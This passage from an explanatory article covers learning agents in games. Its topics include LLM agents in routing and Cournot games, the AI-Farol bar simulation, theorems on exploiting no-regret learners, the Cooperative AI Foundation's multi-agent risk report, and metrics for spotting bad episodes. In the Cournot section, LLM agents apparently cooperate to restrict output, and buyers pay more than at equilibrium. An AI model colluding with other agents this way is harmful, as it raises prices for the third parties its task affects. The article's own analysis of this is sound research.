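In a second game, a new road connects the two routes. At equilibrium everyone uses it and pays 360, more than the 300 that everyone paid before the road existed. Agents given the summary format in the table came very close to this equilibrium, with an average of 17.7 out of 18 taking the new road. With the full transcript in the table, only 4.7 took it on average. We therefore can't judge whether an outcome is good by how close it is to equilibrium.

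These results concern one model from 2024 in two small networks. Goodyear and colleagues did not test reasoning models, partly because of the cost.

### Agents that cooperate instead

According to *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026), language models without special training still struggle with simple repeated decision problems. The paper proposes training them to minimize swap regret. This stricter form of regret also counts what a player could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, so it reveals dominated play.

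*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a different theoretical argument, which does not rely on regret. It considers agents that predict their opponents' next actions and respond to the prediction, and proves that under certain conditions on this reasoning, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular language model meets these conditions.

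In some experiments, LLM agents do not move towards equilibrium. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests them in a game about sharing network resources and in a Cournot game, where firms choose quantities. When prompted to maximise their payoff over several rounds and told that the game is not zero-sum, the agents tend to maximise the total payoff.

Such cooperation is not low-regret play. In the earlier example, two firms face a price of 12 − a − b, and each earns 16 at equilibrium. If they cooperate, each produces 3 and earns 18, while buyers pay 6 instead of 4. A firm that always produced 4.5 against a rival's 3 would earn 20.25, so each cooperating firm has a regret of 2.25 a round. The theorems about no-regret learners therefore do not cover these firms, whose steady play leaves buyers worse off than at equilibrium.

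### A simulated bar that sets its own prices

In the El Farol problem, people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. In *AI-Farol*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) let the bar adjust its price. They simulated one bar and ten customers over 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, using four types of bar and four types of customer, and ran each combination ten times.

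The no-regret customers used MWU to choose among a few candidate rules for when to attend. In one representative run against each bar, Polenakis and colleagues measured a customer's average regret relative to the best of these rules:

| Type of bar | Average regret, round 50 | Average regret, round 300 | Attendance, 1,000 rounds | Total welfare, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.31 |
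| Gaussian-process forecaster | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 8.56 | 42.12 |
| Regression forecaster | −0.32 | 0.12 | 2.11 | 10.24 |

The two forecasters predict demand from past prices and attendance, while the Q-learning bar learns by trial and error which prices are profitable. Average regret fell steadily against three of the four bars, but only two of those three were adaptive, because the third never changed its price. Against the regression forecaster, regret began below zero, peaked at about 0.22 around round 160 and then declined. This is consistent with the no-regret theorem, which limits how high regret can be but does not require it to fall in every round.

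Regret also declined steadily in markets with opposite outcomes. The fixed-price bar lost nearly all its customers and made a loss, while the Q-learning bar was almost full. A customer who stays away from an overpriced bar has little regret, so the regret curves alone do not show whether a market is failing or busy.

Low regret also did not mean that play had settled. With the Q-learning bar, attendance was still rising at 1,000 rounds, and repeated runs differed more, relative to average attendance, at each longer horizon. Polenakis and colleagues consider this consistent with learners still adapting to one another, but note that they did not look for cycles within individual runs.

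Such adaptation is not the only cause of unstable prices. The regression bar's prices also diverged between runs when its customers hardly responded to price. Polenakis and colleagues suspect that the bar treated random variation in attendance as a response to its prices.

### How an opponent can profit from a learner

A no-regret learner protects itself over the long run, but an opponent who knows its update rule can still profit while it adapts. Suppose that Row is a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game and Column is the opponent. Row's regret is Σ M(x(t), y(t)) − T · min over x of M(x, ȳ), where ȳ is Column's average strategy. The sum is Column's total winnings. Subtracting T times the value of the game, v, and rearranging gives

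Column's winnings − T · v = Reg of Row − T · (v − min over x of M(x, ȳ)).

The bracket is v minus the payoff Column could guarantee by always playing ȳ. It cannot be negative, because no strategy guarantees Column more than v. Column's surplus, its winnings above T · v, is therefore at most Row's regret. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, prove the identity for the expected surplus even when the learner sees noisy payoffs.

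Column can obtain such a surplus in matching pennies, where Row wants to match. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare the game to a penalty kick, with Row as the goalkeeper.

1. Row starts at equal probabilities, and Column shows heads. On average neither player wins anything.
2. MWU now shifts Row's probability of heads slightly above 1/2. Column shows tails and wins about η on average.
3. The second round cancels the first in Row's totals, so Row returns to equal probabilities, and Column repeats the two steps.

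Column's average strategy is exactly the equilibrium, so the bracket is zero and the surplus equals Row's regret. With a fixed step size of η = 0.1, Column wins about 0.05 a round forever. If Row instead chooses its step size by Freund and Schapire's formula, the amounts are:

| Rounds | Column's total surplus | Surplus per round | Cap from Row's regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 0.0029 | 237 |
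| 1,000,000 | 294 | 0.00029 | 2,356 |

The gain per round tends to zero, but the total keeps growing with √T.

Column can also profit without changing its strategy if Row hasn't yet learned to avoid bad actions. Suppose Row starts with equal probabilities for its three actions in the version of matching pennies where it can also forfeit 1.5. If Column plays heads with probability 1/2 in every round, its expected gain comes only from Row's forfeits. With η = 0.1, that gain totals about 4.3, nearly all of it in the first 30 rounds.

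*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that both methods work against FTRL learners in general. A fixed strategy earns a surplus of order 1/η for each action the learner has to abandon. Alternating earns a surplus of order ηT with high probability in random games. A smaller step size η reduces the surplus from alternating but increases the surplus from a fixed strategy, because the learner drops bad actions more slowly. The total surplus is smallest when η is of order 1/√T, which makes it of order √T.

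Noisy payoffs do not necessarily protect the learner. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider learners with noisy payoff totals and shrinking steps. Under mild conditions, an opponent who plays a fixed strategy then earns at most a constant, but one who alternates still earns an amount proportional to the sum of the step sizes if the learner remains responsive enough. With steps of order 1/√t, this sum is again of order √T.

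### Exploitation when the game is not zero-sum

Outside zero-sum games, Column's gain need not equal Row's loss, so Row's regret no longer limits Column's gain. *No Coin Left Behind* cites work on auctions in which a seller who knows a buyer's learning rule can take nearly all the gains from trade. The buyer can still have vanishing regret, because regret compares the buyer's payoff with what a fixed action would have earned against the same sequence of prices, and the seller chose those prices.

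However, finding the best way to exploit a learner can be computationally hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, consider an opponent who knows the game and the learner's rule and plans a whole sequence of actions. Their result applies to any fixed deterministic rule that is mean-based in a quantitative sense, including MWU and other FTRL rules with suitable step sizes. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can always find a sequence whose payoff per round is within a small fixed amount of the best possible.

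The proof turns a known hard problem, the independent set problem, into a game. The problem is to find a large group of points in a network with no two connected. In the game, the opponent spends rounds "activating" a point and later collects a reward from it. Activating connected points triggers other responses from the learner that limit the reward, so a plan that earns nearly the maximum would reveal a large independent set.

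This gives learners only limited protection. The theorem is about the worst games in a family whose number of actions can grow with the length of play. It is also about near-optimal plans, and an opponent can gain from a much simpler one. Planning is easy in zero-sum games, where Column's total payoff is within Row's regret bound of the best possible if Column plays a best response to Row's current strategy in every round. The alternating play in matching pennies is an example.

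In all of these theorems, the opponent knows the learner's rule. An opponent of a language-model agent would first have to find out how the agent responds to past play.

### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists "destabilising dynamics" among the risks from interacting AI systems. It describes feedback loops, cycles, chaos and sudden shifts in which a small change, such as the addition of a few agents, alters the behaviour of the whole system.

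The report's main real-world example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The report treats the crash as a feedback loop, not a cycle. It also notes that later studies found high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances.

The report's evidence for cycles is mostly theoretical, including the work on autobidding by Paes Leme and colleagues. The report cites theorems and simulations in which chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents grows, but says there were no known cases of such dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time. It also says that most research on the subject uses small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms.

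According to the report, having a few models make the decisions for a very large number of agents is a particular risk, because those agents may all react to a signal in the same way. The routing experiment with GPT-4o is a small example of agents that share a model crowding together, but it had no comparison group of agents with different models.

The report's possible safeguards include enforced pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses set limits, limits on the size and frequency of learning updates, and regulatory control over whether systems update at the same time. Staggered updates prevent the swings in the traffic model, but the same schedule might not stabilise an advertising market.

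### Measurements that reveal bad episodes

An operator can look for bad episodes by recording the highest average cost over any stretch of a given length. In the pile-up example with 100 drivers, the overall average cost was 1.99 times the optimum, but the average over the worst 100-day stretch was 100 times the optimum. The right length depends on how long the people affected can cope, which was five days for the clinic with the blocked entrance.

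These records have to come from individual runs. If two runs swing in opposite directions, their average can be a flat line.

Losses also need separate figures for each party. In *AI-Farol*, total welfare is the customers' surplus plus the bar's profit, so subtracting the profit shows how the customers did:

| Customers and bar | Total welfare | Bar's profit | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
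| No-regret customers, Q-learning bar | 42.12 | 48.96 | −6.84 |
| Bayesian customers, regression bar | 41.50 | 8.69 | 32.81 |

The first pairing has the highest total welfare of all sixteen, but its customers would have done better by not attending. A no-regret guarantee prevents such losses in the long run only if "never attend" is among the rules the customers can choose from.

Common measures of distance from equilibrium can also hide differences between players. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines exploitability as the average amount that players could gain by deviating. If one of ten players could gain 5 and the others nothing, this average is only 0.5, so an operator should also report the largest gain available to any one player.

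*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tests language models by having them propose strategies for both players of a zero-sum game at once. It scores the strategies by their duality gap, divided by twice the range of payoffs so that different games can be compared. A good score shows that a model can find an equilibrium, but not that it would play one against another agent.

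For interacting agents, the gap has to be measured round by round, which requires their current mixed strategies. A developer could estimate these by giving a language model the same history many times and counting its choices. If that is impractical, the operator can still use the log of actual choices to calculate how much better each player could have done in every round, provided the payoffs of the other actions can be worked out. In the GPT-4o experiment, counting the agents on the emptier route in each round was enough to reveal crowding that the average split had hidden.
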